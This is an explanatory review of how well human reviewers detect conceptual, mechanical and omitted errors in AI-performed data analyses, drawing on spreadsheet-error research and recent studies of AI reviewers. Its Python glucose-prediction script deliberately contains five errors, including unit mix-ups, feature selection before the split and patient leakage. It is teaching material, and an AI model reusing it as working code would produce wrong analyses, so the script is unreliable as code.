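# Which Errors Human Reviewers Catch and Miss in Data Analyses Done by AI

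## Kinds of error and how detection is measured

In an AI-performed data analysis, a scientist supplies the data and a question, and an AI system, usually a language model, writes and runs the code that cleans the data, fits a model and draws the figures. Often it also writes up the result. The scientist, a colleague or a journal referee then has to decide whether to believe it. Redoing the work would defeat the purpose of delegating it, so they review it instead. They read, look at the plots, maybe rerun some of the code, and stop when they are satisfied or out of time. Researchers have rarely measured which errors people catch when they check AI-run science this way, and much of the evidence comes from older work on spreadsheets, software and peer review.

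### What the reviewer has in hand

Reviewers may be given any of the following: the written account, the code, the data, and the outputs (numbers, tables, figures). Studies differ considerably in which of these they provide. Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, gave marketing and sales professionals plain-language explanations of the AI's code. Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoveryAgent*, gave machine-learning researchers a full paper and its codebase.

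Hugie, Irger and colleagues (2026), in *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses*, watched ten biologists analyse their own tissue images with Claude Science, an analysis workbench from Anthropic, and logged what they consulted when checking the work. The biologists consulted images 101 times, the AI's written explanations 50 times, plots and tables 33 times, and code 31 times. They had an advantage because their raw data is a picture and they know what tissue looks like. A table of 5,000 protein levels can't be checked by eye in the same way. Referees may look at even less. One expert in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), commenting on a bug that an AI reviewer had found, said that a human reviewer "would not open up the raw code".

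The order in which reviewers check an analysis can also affect which errors they catch. According to *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?* (2023), analysts often began by working out what the AI had done, and turned to whether the resulting data made sense once they noticed a problem in the output. If they notice no problem, they may never check whether the data makes sense. Some errors show only when the reviewer compares two parts of the analysis. In an example from *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (2026), trial accounts are left out according to the written rationale but included in the database query, and each looks fine when read alone.

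### Kinds of error

A *conceptual error* is a flaw in the plan of the analysis, such as an unsuitable model, a misreading of the question or *data leakage*. Data leakage occurs when a model is trained on information that would not be available at prediction time, which makes its measured accuracy too high. A *mechanical error* is a mistake in carrying out a sound plan, such as a shifted index, a wrong cell or a missed unit conversion.

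The psychologists Donald Norman and James Reason distinguished mistakes, where the intention is wrong, from slips and lapses, where the intention is right but a physical action or memory fails. *Revisiting the Panko-Halverson Taxonomy of Spreadsheet Errors* (Panko, 2008) based a revised classification of spreadsheet errors on this distinction. A language model has no hands, and its memory doesn't get overloaded the way a person's does, so for AI-written code the terms can only describe the fault, not how it came about.

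An *omission* is something the analysis needed but does not contain. It can be mechanical (a forgotten filter) or conceptual (a confounder nobody considered), and either way there is no faulty line for a reviewer to find. Panko thought people were unlikely to detect an omission by looking at the spreadsheet. The reviewer has to know from another source what the analysis should contain.

A *silent error* lets the code run to the end and return a wrong result without warning. Any of the kinds above can be silent, and in AI-performed analyses a great many are. Yan, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Fail Loudly*, ran a data-analysis agent called DS-STAR on 1,054 benchmark tasks and audited the 580 runs that scored zero. In 405 of them, the agent had delivered a normal-looking wrong answer. One example is a join between two tables that succeeded but lost a whole year of data. *Can Coding Agents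 Reproduce Official Statistics?* (2026) measures errors among programs that ran, which is closer to what a reviewer faces. Between 21% and 65% of those programs were silently wrong, depending on the set-up, so the fact that code ran is very weak evidence that its answer is right. Wrong filters were the main problem in the worst set-up, and wrong table shapes and units were the main problems in the better ones.

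### Five errors in one script

Suppose a hospital laboratory wants to predict blood glucose from protein levels, and an AI system writes this:

```python
import pandas as pd
from sklearn.feature_selection import SelectKBest, f_regression
from sklearn.linear_model import Ridge
from sklearn.metrics import mean_absolute_error, r2_score
from sklearn.model_selection import train_test_split

# 80 patients, three blood samples each, 5,000 proteins per sample
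df = pd.read_csv("samples.csv")
df = df.iloc[0:len(df) - 1]

# Blood glucose in mg/dL
glucose = df["glucose"]
proteins = df.drop(columns=["patient_id", "glucose"])

# Keep the 50 proteins most strongly related to glucose
proteins = SelectKBest(f_regression, k=50).fit_transform(proteins, glucose)

proteins_train, proteins_test, glucose_train, glucose_test = train_test_split(
    proteins, glucose, test_size=0.25, random_state=0)
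pred = Ridge().fit(proteins_train, glucose_train).predict(proteins_test)

print(f"R2 = {r2_score(glucose_test, pred):.2f}")
print(f"Mean error = {mean_absolute_error(glucose_test, pred):.1f} mg/dL")
```

The script holds back a quarter of the rows as a test set, fits a linear model to the rest, and prints R² (the share of the variation in glucose that the predictions account for) and the average size of the error. It doesn't show that the file records glucose in mmol/L, or that the laboratory ran the samples on six plates, with most of the diabetic patients on two of them.

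The code contains five errors. Python slices already exclude their end index, so `len(df) - 1` drops the last sample. The code never converts the glucose values to mg/dL, which requires multiplying them by about 18. `SelectKBest` chooses its 50 proteins using every row, including those later used as the test set, so the test data influence the model. `train_test_split` then shuffles rows when it should keep each patient's samples together. With a quarter of the rows held out at random, about 94% of the test samples have another sample from the same patient in the training data. The last error involves differences between plates. Instruments drift from one plate to the next, so protein levels can partly reflect which plate a sample was on, and a model can use that difference to predict high glucose without using any biology.

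| Error | What a reader of the code sees | What a reader of the results sees |
|---|---|---|
| Last row dropped | A `- 1` that looks odd, or looks like the deliberate removal of a totals row | Nothing. The script prints no sample count, and one row in 240 hardly moves the figures |
| Glucose in the wrong unit | A comment giving mg/dL and nothing against it. The values in the file (around 5, where mg/dL would be around 100) give it away | A correct R², and a mean error 18 times too small. A printed 0.9 mg/dL is really about 16, and someone who knows glucose meters may balk |
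| Proteins selected before the split | Two steps in the wrong order, each correct by itself | An R² that is too high, which looks like success |
| Repeated samples treated as independent | A standard function call. The comment about three samples per patient is the only clue | Again a high R² |
| Plate missing | No line to look at | Nothing, unless somebody plots the predictions plate by plate |

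The dropped row is a mechanical error, and most people would call the two splitting faults conceptual. The glucose error could be either. If the plan included a conversion that the code lacks, the error is mechanical. If the system misread the column as mg/dL, the error is conceptual, though the code is identical. It could also be classed as an omission, because a multiplication is missing. Even selecting before splitting could be mechanical, if someone who knew the correct order pasted two blocks of code in the wrong one.

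Human raters have the same problem. Panko and a colleague, Richard Halverson, sorted 209 spreadsheet errors and disagreed over only one, which three participants had made by adding expenses to revenues instead of subtracting them. One rater called it a logic error and the other a mechanical one, and they settled on mechanical. Their agreement is impressive, but they had devised the categories themselves. Panko (2008), in *Thinking is Bad*, also cautions that the distinction between mistakes and slips suits research that observes people at work, and needs validation before anyone applies it to finished spreadsheets. Raters of AI code get the finished product, perhaps with a log. Any detection rate for "conceptual" or "mechanical" errors is therefore somewhat uncertain.

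### Seeded errors

The *detection rate* is the share of the errors present that one reviewer, working alone, finds. The errors found are easy to count, but to know how many are present, researchers plant errors themselves, known as *seeded* errors.

Queen and colleagues did much of the work of planting errors by hand. They began with a paper that AI agents had written about one of their system's protein-prediction runs. Language models proposed 75 ways of misrepresenting its results. The researchers discarded those the models had rated easy, then manually removed duplicates and changes that almost nobody could find in the time allowed, which left 36. Four machine-learning researchers had an hour to review the corrupted paper and the code without AI tools. Between them they reported 21 problems, one of which matched a planted error, where a match meant identifying the specific altered claim.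 One match in 144 chances (four people, 36 errors) is a detection rate of 0.7%. Four others, who could question an AI agent with access to the full research log, found an average of 3.5 of the 36 errors, or about 10%.

The 0.7% figure is not a reliable estimate of how often people catch errors in AI-performed analyses, because the groups were tiny and the easy errors had been removed before anyone started. The planted errors were also false statements about an analysis rather than faults in the analysis itself. The 20 findings that matched no planted error may include real flaws in the AI's paper, because the scoring compared findings only with the planted list.

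Experimenters who plant errors decide how hard those errors are to find. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers to test AI reviewers. The first batch was far too easy, so Litvak made subtler errors, partly by deleting text. The best system then caught 71, and the seven errors that no system caught were all omissions. Difficulty can also vary between studies of human reviewers, so comparing two kinds of error within one study is safer than comparing detection rates between studies. Even within one study, the planted slips may have been easier examples of their kind than the planted mistakes were of theirs.

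A reviewer who flags every line has a perfect detection rate, so *false alarms* must also be counted. Litvak did not measure them, although one model made 704 comments to get 66 catches. Measuring them requires material known to be free of errors. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (2026) describes a test with 65 planted defects in AI-written code and 69 defect-free changes as controls. The AI reviewers that detected the most defects also rejected the most defect-free changes. False alarms can do harm if people act on them. Panko (2007), in *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing*, describes an experiment in which students with a grammar checker made more grammatical errors than students without one, because they often accepted its wrong suggestions.

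Researchers also have to decide what counts as finding an error. In *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026), Anthropic's Haiku model accepted 28 wrong code changes in one configuration, but named the defect in 16 of those reviews. Those 16 count as detections if the measure is the reviewer's comments, but not if it is the verdict. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, Law, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how accurate an AI's data claims, some of them deliberately wrong, seemed to crowdworkers. A lower rating for a wrong claim is a good sign, but it does not mean that the person could say what was wrong.

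### Natural errors

*Natural errors* are the ones people and AI systems make in real work. They avoid the artificiality of seeding, but their total number is unknown. Lee, Szegda and colleagues (2026), in *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review*, studied 72 time-series projects by graduate students, so the analyses were human work. About five fellow students reviewed each project using its report and source code, and the instructor merged their comments. The merged lists averaged 5.3 issues per project in 2021 and 9.9 in 2024. An AI reviewer then added six or seven major findings per project that no human had raised, including code that ran without error messages but computed the wrong quantity. The share of errors the students caught can't be calculated, because nobody knows how many each project contained.

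Lists of natural errors also depend on where researchers look for them. *AI-Generated Code Issues* (2026) counts 54 algorithmic errors in developers' conversations with AI and seven in the code they committed to their projects, probably because developers rarely commit code whose logic is visibly wrong. Someone who studied only the committed code would conclude that AI seldom makes algorithmic errors.

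Panko notes that with several reviewers, one can statistically estimate how many errors remain undiscovered. In the simplest version, two people review the same work independently. If one finds *a* errors, the other finds *b*, and *m* appear on both lists, the estimated total is *a* × *b* / *m*. For example, if they find 10 and 8 errors, with 4 in common, the estimated total is 20. They have found 14 different errors between them, so an estimated six remain. The estimate tends to be too low because both reviewers are likely to find the same easy errors, which raises *m*, and because an omission that neither could have noticed isn't included in any of the three counts.

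### How much lone inspectors find

Seeded-error experiments on spreadsheets report fairly similar detection rates. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) gives an average of 60% over nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants. In one of them, people working alone found 63% of the errors and teams of three found 83%. A lone inspector finds roughly half to two thirds of the errors.

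Detection rates for software are less settled. The same 2016 review gives 20% to 40% for single inspectors, while *Thinking is Bad* had given 40% to 60%. Named laboratory experiments support the lower range. In one of them, individuals found 23% of seeded errors and teams of three found 44%.

These figures probably overstate how well reviewers catch errors in analyses done by AI. The inspectors behind the 2008 figures went through every formula or every line. The biologists checking Claude Science did not do this, and few referees would attempt it.

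### Three competing views

An average detection rate of 60% does not show which errors make up the 40% that reviewers miss. One view, based on research on human error and spreadsheets, is that reviewers catch slips and miss mistakes of reasoning, so the stray `- 1` in the glucose script should be among the first errors they find. Another view is that experts do the reverse. They object at once to how the script treats repeated samples but never notice the `- 1`, because they seldom read the code. A third view is that the kind of error matters less than its visibility. People catch errors that show up in whatever they are looking at, and nearly everyone overlooks the missing plate.

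## The view that reviewers catch slips and miss mistakes of reasoning

Most of the evidence for this view comes from the work of Raymond Panko, an information systems researcher at the University of Hawaii who has published on spreadsheet errors since the 1990s. The argument starts from the visible signs an error leaves. Suppose someone means to add up column C but types D. The formula no longer matches the ones on either side of it, and probably doesn't match its own label, so a reviewer can see that there is a mistake without knowing the right answer.

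Suppose someone believes that a company's overall profit margin is the average of its branches' margins, which is generally false when the branches differ in size. That person will calculate the average correctly, label it accurately and copy it across twelve months without a slip. The cells will all be consistent with each other, so a reviewer can find the mistake only by working out separately how the margin should have been calculated.

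Aurigemma and Panko (2010) make this point in *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* about conceptual and mechanical errors, which they call planning and execution errors. A developer makes a planning error while thinking, before entering anything in the cell, so the error is less likely to leave evidence in the spreadsheet.

### The parallel with proofreading

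Proofreading shows a similar contrast. In *Thinking is Bad*, Panko gives detection rates of about 85% to 95% for typing errors that produce a non-word, such as "ther" for "there", and about 70% for errors that produce a different real word, such as "love" for "live". Rates for grammatical errors are far lower. A reader can reject "ther" on sight but has to follow the meaning of the sentence to see that "love" is wrong. The exact rates are uncertain, since Panko's 2016 review gives 81% for simple spelling errors and 66% for complex ones.

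The figure of 85% to 95% is too optimistic for someone reviewing AI-written code that has already run. A misspelt variable or column name is the programming equivalent of "ther", and Python stops with an error message when it reaches one, so few of these reach a reviewer. The slips that remain are mostly of the "love" kind. They are names and numbers that are valid but wrong, such as a real column holding the wrong measurement, or the stray `- 1` in the glucose script.

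In *Thinking is Bad*, Panko extended the idea to spreadsheets with a rough table of detection rates. The rates are 85% to 99% for typing and pointing slips, 40% to 60% for wrong formulas, and about zero for errors in the overall model, including omissions. These figures draw on studies of people building spreadsheets as well as people checking them. Builders constantly correct their own typing, often within seconds, which is a different task from reviewing a finished file.

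People solving statistics problems show a similar pattern. *Spreadsheet Errors* (Panko, 2000) cites a 1984 study by C. M. Allwood in which people found and corrected only about half of their logical errors and a much smaller share of their omissions. Allwood also noticed that they caught many errors when they paused to go over recent work, even though they didn't suspect a mistake. Analysts who examine the data only after an AI's output looks wrong would not catch errors this way.

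### Panko's inspection experiment

Panko (1999), in *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, planted eight errors in a spreadsheet and had 60 undergraduates inspect it, first alone and then in 20 groups of three. Individuals found 63% of the errors and groups found 83%. The groups pooled the errors their members had already found but discovered no new ones when they met, and one group left out an error that a member had found.

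*Compliance-Appropriate Spreadsheet Testing* (Panko, 2006) reports that the students who found 63% of the errors had to keep working for 45 minutes. Students in another group, who could leave when they felt they had done all they could, stopped after 32 minutes on average and found 52%. Scientists reviewing an AI's code can also stop when they choose, so the lower figure is probably the better guide.

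Differences in detection rates between kinds of error support the view. *Spreadsheet Errors* reports detection near 90% only for typing and pointing errors in short formulas. Detection was far lower for logic errors and omissions, which fits the view, but it was also far lower for such mechanical errors in long formulas. A wrong cell reference is the same kind of error whether the formula has two terms or twelve, so the kind of error can't be the whole explanation.

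The experiment is also too small to settle much. It used eight errors, about two for each of these four categories, so the detection rate for a whole category may depend on how obvious one particular error was. *Spreadsheet Presentation and Error Detection* (Galletta, Hartzel and colleagues, 1996) also used eight errors, in a study of layout.

### Errors that students really made

Studying natural errors avoids some of these problems. In Panko (1996), *Hitting the Wall*, 72 business students built spreadsheets to price a wall in brick or lava rock. Their models contained 30 errors: 17 omissions, 13 logic errors and no mechanical errors. Panko then gave most of the students a short lesson in debugging and asked them to check their own models, without saying whether anything was wrong. Of these students, 19 had faulty models, and three of the 19 found and fixed the problem. None of the students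 with correct models changed anything.

The finished models contained errors of reasoning but no slips, which fits the view. This is only weak evidence that people are good at catching slips, because there may never have been many to catch. Panko puts the accuracy of simple typing actions at 99.5% to 99.8%. The 72 models had 864 cells for plain numbers, so if typing each number counts as one action, we would expect about two to four slips before anyone checked anything. Panko also concedes that some of the logic errors may have been mechanical.

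The omissions also fit this view poorly. Eleven of the 17 came from forgetting that each work crew had two people. In the 2016 review, Panko discussed a later study with the same task and called this type of error a lapse. Panko blamed the wording of the problem, which packed several numbers into two sentences and overloaded people's memory. Norman and Reason group lapses with slips. By that classification, at least a third of the surviving errors were failures to carry out a sound plan.

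These students were also checking their own work, and Panko suspected that the mindset that led someone to make an error might also keep them from noticing it. A scientist reviewing an AI's analysis did not write the code, but if they dictated the plan, they could miss errors in it for the same reason.

Aurigemma and Panko tested something closer to ordinary review. They took spreadsheets in which undergraduates had projected two years of income for a maker of microwave slow cookers. The problem had a known solution, so the researchers could count the errors, and they found 97 in 44 spreadsheets. They gave other students one spreadsheet each and told them it might or might not be correct. The reviewers had to name each faulty cell, describe the error and explain how to fix it. Separately, five students ran two checking programs, Excel's own error checker and a product called Spreadsheet Professional,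 and judged whether the programs had usefully flagged each error.

| Kind of error | Number present | Found by reviewers | Flagged by software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning (conceptual) | 81 | 39 (48%) | 2 of 810 chances (0.25%) |
| Execution (mechanical) | 16 | 11 (69%) | 3 of 160 chances (1.9%) |
| All, as reported | 97 | 54 (56%) | 5 of 970 chances (0.5%) |

Reviewers' detection rate was 21 percentage points higher for execution errors than for planning errors. This is the spreadsheet result most relevant to the view, because nobody planted the errors and each reviewer worked alone on someone else's file. However, the gap could be due to chance. If reviewers were equally good at finding both kinds of error, a split at least this unusual would occur about 17% of the time by Fisher's exact test. The 95% interval for the gap runs from −6 points, which would mean planning errors were slightly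 easier to find, to +41.

Sixteen execution errors are too few, since a study would need around 90 errors of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 21 points. Even the 17% is a little generous, because the test treats the errors as independent. All the errors in one spreadsheet went to the same reviewer, and a careless reviewer would miss several together.

The paper's counts are also inconsistent. It gives the number of reviewers as 44 in one place and 33 in another. The two kinds of error add up to 97, the reported total, yet a note mentions four errors that the researchers could not classify. Detections of the two kinds add up to 50, but the reported total is 54. The reviewers may have caught all four unclassified errors, but then there should be 101 errors altogether.

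If those four detections all belong with the planning errors, reviewers found 43 of the 81 planning errors (53%), and the gap shrinks to 16 points. If they all belong with the execution errors, reviewers found 15 of 16 of those, and the gap becomes large and statistically significant.

Some errors may also have been put in the wrong category. Powell, Baker and Lawson (2008), in *A critical review of the literature on spreadsheet errors*, note that a typing slip in a finished spreadsheet can look exactly like an error of logic, and Aurigemma and Panko had only finished spreadsheets to work from when they classified the errors. Moving three or four errors from one category to the other would noticeably change the 69%.

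### Anderson's fifteen errors

The most detailed figures for individual errors come from Warren Anderson's 2004 master's thesis at Massey University in New Zealand, whose results Aurigemma and Panko reproduce. Anderson planted 15 errors in a spreadsheet and asked 65 people, with an average of 6.8 years of spreadsheet experience, to inspect it in a simulated version of Excel. On average, they found 37% of the errors. Anderson also tried 11 checking programs on the same file and gave partial credit when a program almost caught an error.

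The classification of errors below as conceptual or mechanical is a judgement based on their short labels and is not in the original table. Five of the errors could fit either category. For example, adding instead of multiplying closely resembles the one error that Panko and Halverson's raters disagreed about.

| Error | Likely kind | Found by people | Score of checking programs |
|---|---|---|---|
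| Range is incorrect | Mechanical | 57% | 9% |
| Sum counts additional cells | Mechanical | 57% | 9% |
| Typed 25 instead of C25 | Mechanical | 55% | 36% |
| Incomplete range | Mechanical | 52% | 55% |
| Formula adds the wrong cell | Mechanical | 42% | 55% |
| Typing error in the data | Mechanical | 32% | 0% |
| Value stored as text | Mechanical | 15% | 82% |
| Omits a variable | Conceptual | 58% | 18% |
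| Sums values that should not be summed | Conceptual | 17% | 0% |
| Year-2000 date problem | Conceptual | 2% | 36% |
| Wrong order of operations | Either | 57% | 9% |
| Counting function (COUNTIF), first case | Either | 51% | 18% |
| Adds instead of multiplies | Either | 38% | 55% |
| Counting function (COUNTIF), second case | Either | 8% | 9% |
| Lookup function (VLOOKUP) | Either | 6% | 9% |

On average, people found 44% of the mechanical errors and 26% of the conceptual ones, which somewhat supports Panko's view. The rate for mechanical errors stays higher whether all five doubtful errors are counted as mechanical or as conceptual. But with so few errors, a gap of that size could easily result from which ones Anderson happened to plant.

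The spread within each kind is much larger. Detection rates run from 15% to 57% for mechanical errors and from 2% to 58% for conceptual ones. The error that people found most often in the experiment was an omitted variable, although Panko's rough table puts omissions at about zero. We can't tell from the label how Anderson planted it. If the variable was still visible elsewhere on the sheet, its absence from a formula would have been much easier to notice than the absence of a factor nobody had thought of. The error could also be classed as a lapse, and therefore as mechanical, which would leave only two clearly conceptual errors, at 17% and 2%. Those rates would fit the view very well, but two errors are little evidence.

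The results for mechanical errors fit the view less well, since reviewers caught none of them at a rate close to 85%. The value stored as text is about as mechanical as an error can be, but 85% of experienced users missed it. Such a value can look like any other number, but Excel's SUM function skips it when adding up a range. The checking programs scored 82% on this error because they test how a cell is stored, which a person can't see by looking at the sheet.

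### Whether planted errors resemble real ones

Supporters of the view can answer Anderson's table with a good argument from Aurigemma and Panko, that planted errors are not like natural ones. Software testers have planted faults since the 1970s to estimate how many real ones remain. Testers who find 80% of the planted faults infer that they have probably found about 80% of the real ones too. In practice the method has worked for faults that are easy to find and failed for difficult ones. People who plant faults tend to pick simple ones that they can define and keep track of, and it is hard to deliberately make the sort of error that people make without noticing. Aurigemma and Panko add that the planted errors in the earlier spreadsheet experiments were not matched to the types and frequencies of real ones, and that few were errors of subject knowledge or missing logic.

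The problem is worse for conceptual errors than for slips. An experimenter usually plants an error by changing one thing in a correct spreadsheet. The rest of the sheet still follows the correct plan, so a planted conceptual error clashes with it much as a typing error would. Mistakes of reasoning are supposed to be hard to find because they are consistent with the work around them.

An older test of checking software shows this. In *Spreadsheet Auditing Software*, first presented in 2001, Nixon and O'Hara (2010) tested five sets of checking tools on a sales-reporting spreadsheet with 17 planted errors, and scored each set from 0 to 3 on every error. One error, the same mistake as in the profit margins above, was to average a column of percentages when the correct figure had to be calculated from the totals. A person could easily make this mistake throughout a spreadsheet, but here it was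 planted in a single total. The tools scored an average of 2.6 out of 3 on it, partly because the formula differed from its neighbours.

The two planted omissions make the contrast even clearer. The tools averaged 1.2 when the experimenters removed a row from only one worksheet, and 0.4 when they removed a row from every worksheet, which left the worksheets consistent with one another.

The tools earned between 27% and 84% of the available points overall. David Nixon, who ran four of the five tests, already knew where the errors were and had to judge how likely an auditor was to notice each one, which could have made his marking too generous. But the 84% came from the fifth test, in which an experienced user from the British customs service searched without knowing where the errors were, so prior knowledge can't explain all of the tools' success.

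Software flagged 0.5% of the natural errors in Aurigemma and Panko's spreadsheets. The students who did the scoring knew where every error was and had instructions to give the programs the benefit of the doubt. A journal version of the work, Aurigemma and Panko (2014), *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Static Analysis Programs Versus Manual Inspection*, reports that the programs performed very poorly on every category of natural error.

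The fall from 84% to 0.5% exaggerates the difference between planted and natural errors. Nixon and O'Hara let their testers use coloured maps of the spreadsheet and then investigate by hand, while Aurigemma and Panko counted only automatic flags. Powell, Baker and Lawson got a contrary result when they audited 50 spreadsheets from working businesses, running software first and then reading the remaining formulas. According to Aurigemma and Panko, the auditors found only 17.8% of the errors by reading and nearly all the rest with software tools, including maps.

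Aurigemma and Panko suspect that the auditors missed many planning errors. The auditors spent an average of 3.25 hours on each spreadsheet and, in this first batch, did not talk to the people who had built it. The suspicion is plausible, but nobody knows how many errors the auditors missed. Aurigemma and Panko also admit that their own students' errors may differ from those made in real businesses.

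Whether errors are planted or natural seems to matter much less for human reviewers, at least on average. People found 56% of the natural errors, close to the 60% average for planted ones. The objection to planting is therefore minor for overall detection rates, but more serious for comparisons between kinds of error, because planting may make conceptual errors look easier to find than they are. If so, Anderson's experiment understates the gap that Panko expects.

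An AI system's own mistakes are probably more like the students' errors than like planted ones. A system that misreads a column will often write the code, the comments and the summary from the same misreading, so all three will be consistent with each other. The trial-accounts example was an exception, because its rationale contradicted its query. An experimenter who puts a wrong model into a sound AI-performed analysis creates that kind of contradiction, unless they also change the comments, the write-up and every later step to match.

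## The view that experts catch conceptual flaws and miss errors in the code

A reviewer can spot a slip only by looking at the place where it happened. People in the spreadsheet experiments could hardly avoid doing so, because they had little except the spreadsheet to look at, and some of them had to go through every formula. A scientist reviewing an AI-performed analysis also has a written account and figures, and can judge the analysis without opening the script. According to the opposite view, experts usually do this, spending their time on the argument, where they catch conceptual errors, and missing errors in the code because they don't read it.

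### Why experts leave the code closed

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* provides some of the most direct testimony. In the study, 45 scientists spent 469 hours judging 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The criticisms came from the journals' own referees and from three AI reviewers, running on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, which could open the papers' files and run code. The scientists rated whether each criticism was correct, significant and backed by evidence, and they could add comments.

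In 28 comments, experts praised an AI reviewer for inspecting the submitted code. Some of these inspections found bugs or data leakage that were not apparent from the manuscript. One comment concerned a physics paper that used a neural network to approximate the wavefunction of a solid. The formula in the main text multiplied two determinants, one for each electron spin, but the paper's algorithm seemed to multiply two identical ones. GPT-5.2 found that the code allowed for more than one version and objected that readers could not tell which one the researchers had used. The expert was impressed and said of checking code, "I am not doing it on a regular basis", explaining that it would take too much time.

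The amount of code helps explain why experts miss errors in it. About three quarters of the submissions included source code. Half the papers had 18 code files or more, and one had 8,285.

Still, we can't tell from 28 comments how many errors in the code the human referees missed. The wavefunction example is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the formula and the algorithm were both in the manuscript, so a referee could have noticed that they conflicted without opening the code.

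The scientists' complaints about the AI reviewers support the other half of the view, that experts are good judges of the argument. The most common complaint, in 54 comments, was that the AI did not know what a field treats as normal. GPT-5.2 faulted a particle physics paper for leaving out details that outsiders would need to reproduce its fits. The expert replied that these details stay inside CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and that nobody expects authors to publish them. A reviewer who doesn't know a field's norms can list departures from textbook practice but will struggle to say which ones matter.

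### The same projects reviewed by people and by AI agents

Lee and colleagues come closer to measuring the difference, because their student reviewers and AI agents had the same reports and source code. The 72 projects all used partially observed Markov process models, which treat the data as a noisy record of something nobody can observe directly, such as the true number of infected people in a city. Groups of two or three students each spent about two weeks on a project. The instructor graded the student reviewers on how well they identified weaknesses, which gave them more reason to look closely than most referees have.

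Four AI agents then reviewed every project. All of them used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, could run the code, and could raise at most 15 points per project. One had no special instructions. The other three had a 13-item checklist of good practice for these models. Of those three, one also had the course's catalogue of common errors, one could write new instructions for itself as it worked, and one had to challenge each finding before reporting it.

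On average, each agent raised only 32% to 36% of the issues that human reviewers had raised. The agent without a checklist also made about 12 points per project that no human reviewer had made.

Many of those extra points were about the code:

- A disease model counted recoveries in a variable that the rest of the analysis treated as new infections.
- A script loaded its data in reverse chronological order.
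- A setting gave stock-market data 365 observations a year, when there are only about 252 trading days.
- A particle filter ran on simulated data instead of the real series. A particle filter scores a model by simulating many possible histories and giving more weight to those that fit the observations, so here the score had nothing to do with the real data.

All of these are silent errors. The agent also found observations that had disappeared without warning, and parameter values in the text that differed from those in the code.

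Two cases that Lee and colleagues checked themselves show how serious such errors can be. In the written model for one project from 2022, people lost their immunity at a rate that depended on how many had recovered, but the code used the number currently infected. The written model was right, so this was a clear mechanical error. All four agents found it, but none of the human reviewers reported it.

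In a 2025 project, the students compared a disease model with a second version that added immigration. They changed the relevant settings but never rebuilt the model, so the second version almost certainly ran without immigration, and the comparison was worthless. Only the agent without a checklist noticed the error.

People, for their part, raised 271 issues that all four agents missed, a little under four per project.

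| Theme | Issues only people raised | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Argument and narrative | 79 (29%) | A variable called "peak rodent year" that the report never properly defined |
| Statistical and scientific interpretation | 77 (28%) | A flat likelihood curve that the authors blamed on convergence trouble, when the data may simply not determine the parameter |
| Presentation | 60 (22%) | Reversed time axes, missing captions |
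| How to improve the model | 40 (15%) | A weekly cycle in COVID counts that called for a different measurement model |
| Domain and data context | 15 (6%) | A spike in cases in Georgia that came from a backlog at one facility |

The last example shows how a person can add information that reading the code would not reveal. The reviewer thought the spike looked odd, searched the news, and found a report that about 12,000 of the cases came from a single facility in Atlanta catching up on its reporting.

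### How far these lists support the view

The agents found bugs and the people found problems of meaning, which seems to fit the view, but the human list is less about conceptual errors than its headings suggest. Complaints about captions don't identify errors in the analysis, and suggesting a better model is a different skill from noticing that the present one is wrong. Some of the points about argument asked for more background in the introduction. Only the points about interpretation and domain context, about a third of the 271, are clearly about what the data and results mean.

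The lists also leave out everything that people and agents both found, which could include many bugs. They show where people and agents differed, but not what share of coding or conceptual errors the people detected.

AI systems also did most of the sorting. One set of agents decided which findings matched, and Claude grouped the 271 issues into themes. The researchers checked the matches by hand in 20 projects and judged 75% of them clearly right and 7.4% wrong. That is reassuring, but the argument here depends on findings the agents left unmatched, and the researchers checked only a few of those.

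One of these few was a borderline case. A project had confused the number of people infected at a given moment with the number of new infections since the last report. All four agents identified the error. The human review said only that the noise in the model was perhaps "a misfit", and the matching agents counted that as a separate issue. Lee and colleagues find this decision reasonable, although they think the human comment was a reaction to the same error. The error is therefore a miss in a simple count of hits and misses, even though the reviewers had noticed a symptom of it.

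We also don't know that reviewers missed the bugs because they didn't read the code. Lee and colleagues say that human reviewers "typically do not read and execute source code", but they did not record what these students opened. In the project with the immunity bug, at least one reviewer had evidently read the code that drew the figures, and reviewers still missed the bug. That reviewer complained that a plot labelled as differenced data showed differenced logarithms, while the plot beside it used data without logarithms, and added that nobody could tell this without studying the source code. Reviewers also missed the infection mix-up, which was visible in the report as well as in the code.

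The biggest limitation for this view is that the reviewers were students, not experts. The instructor also commented, but the individual reviews are not public, so we can't separate the expert's contribution from the students'. People also wrote and reviewed these analyses for a course on these methods. A biologist who receives a script from an AI system may know far less about the method, and would probably have more trouble with the code than these students did.

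### Conceptual errors that reviewers miss

There is fairly good evidence that reviewers miss errors in code, though it doesn't show how often. The evidence that they catch conceptual errors is much weaker, and some evidence suggests that they miss those too.

In Lee and colleagues' own study, the agents with checklists found many conceptual faults that people had not raised. In about 13 of the 16 projects from 2021, the agent with the course's catalogue of errors objected that the students had not compared their elaborate model with a simple one. The comparison matters because an elaborate model that can't beat a simple forecast may not be worth much. The omission is conceptual and visible from the report alone, yet the students and instructor repeatedly let it pass.

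The human reviewers also missed a misuse of the profile likelihood, a standard way to work out how precisely the data determine a parameter. The analyst fixes that parameter at a series of values and refits all the others each time. One project skipped the refitting, picked out the best results from an earlier search, and presented the confidence intervals as if they came from a true profile. All four agents objected. Lee and colleagues think the agents exaggerated the harm, since the shortcut is a useful first approximation, but they agree that the label was wrong.

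These were students, but the 45 scientists who judged the *Nature*-family reviews made a similar observation about expert referees. They praised the AI reviewers most often for statistical and methodological rigour, in 45 comments, compared with the 28 about reading code. The AI reviewers had caught missing validation splits, poor reporting of uncertainty, and data points wrongly treated as independent, all of which human referees often overlooked. The repeated samples in the glucose script involve the same mistake about independence, and on this view an expert should object to it at once.

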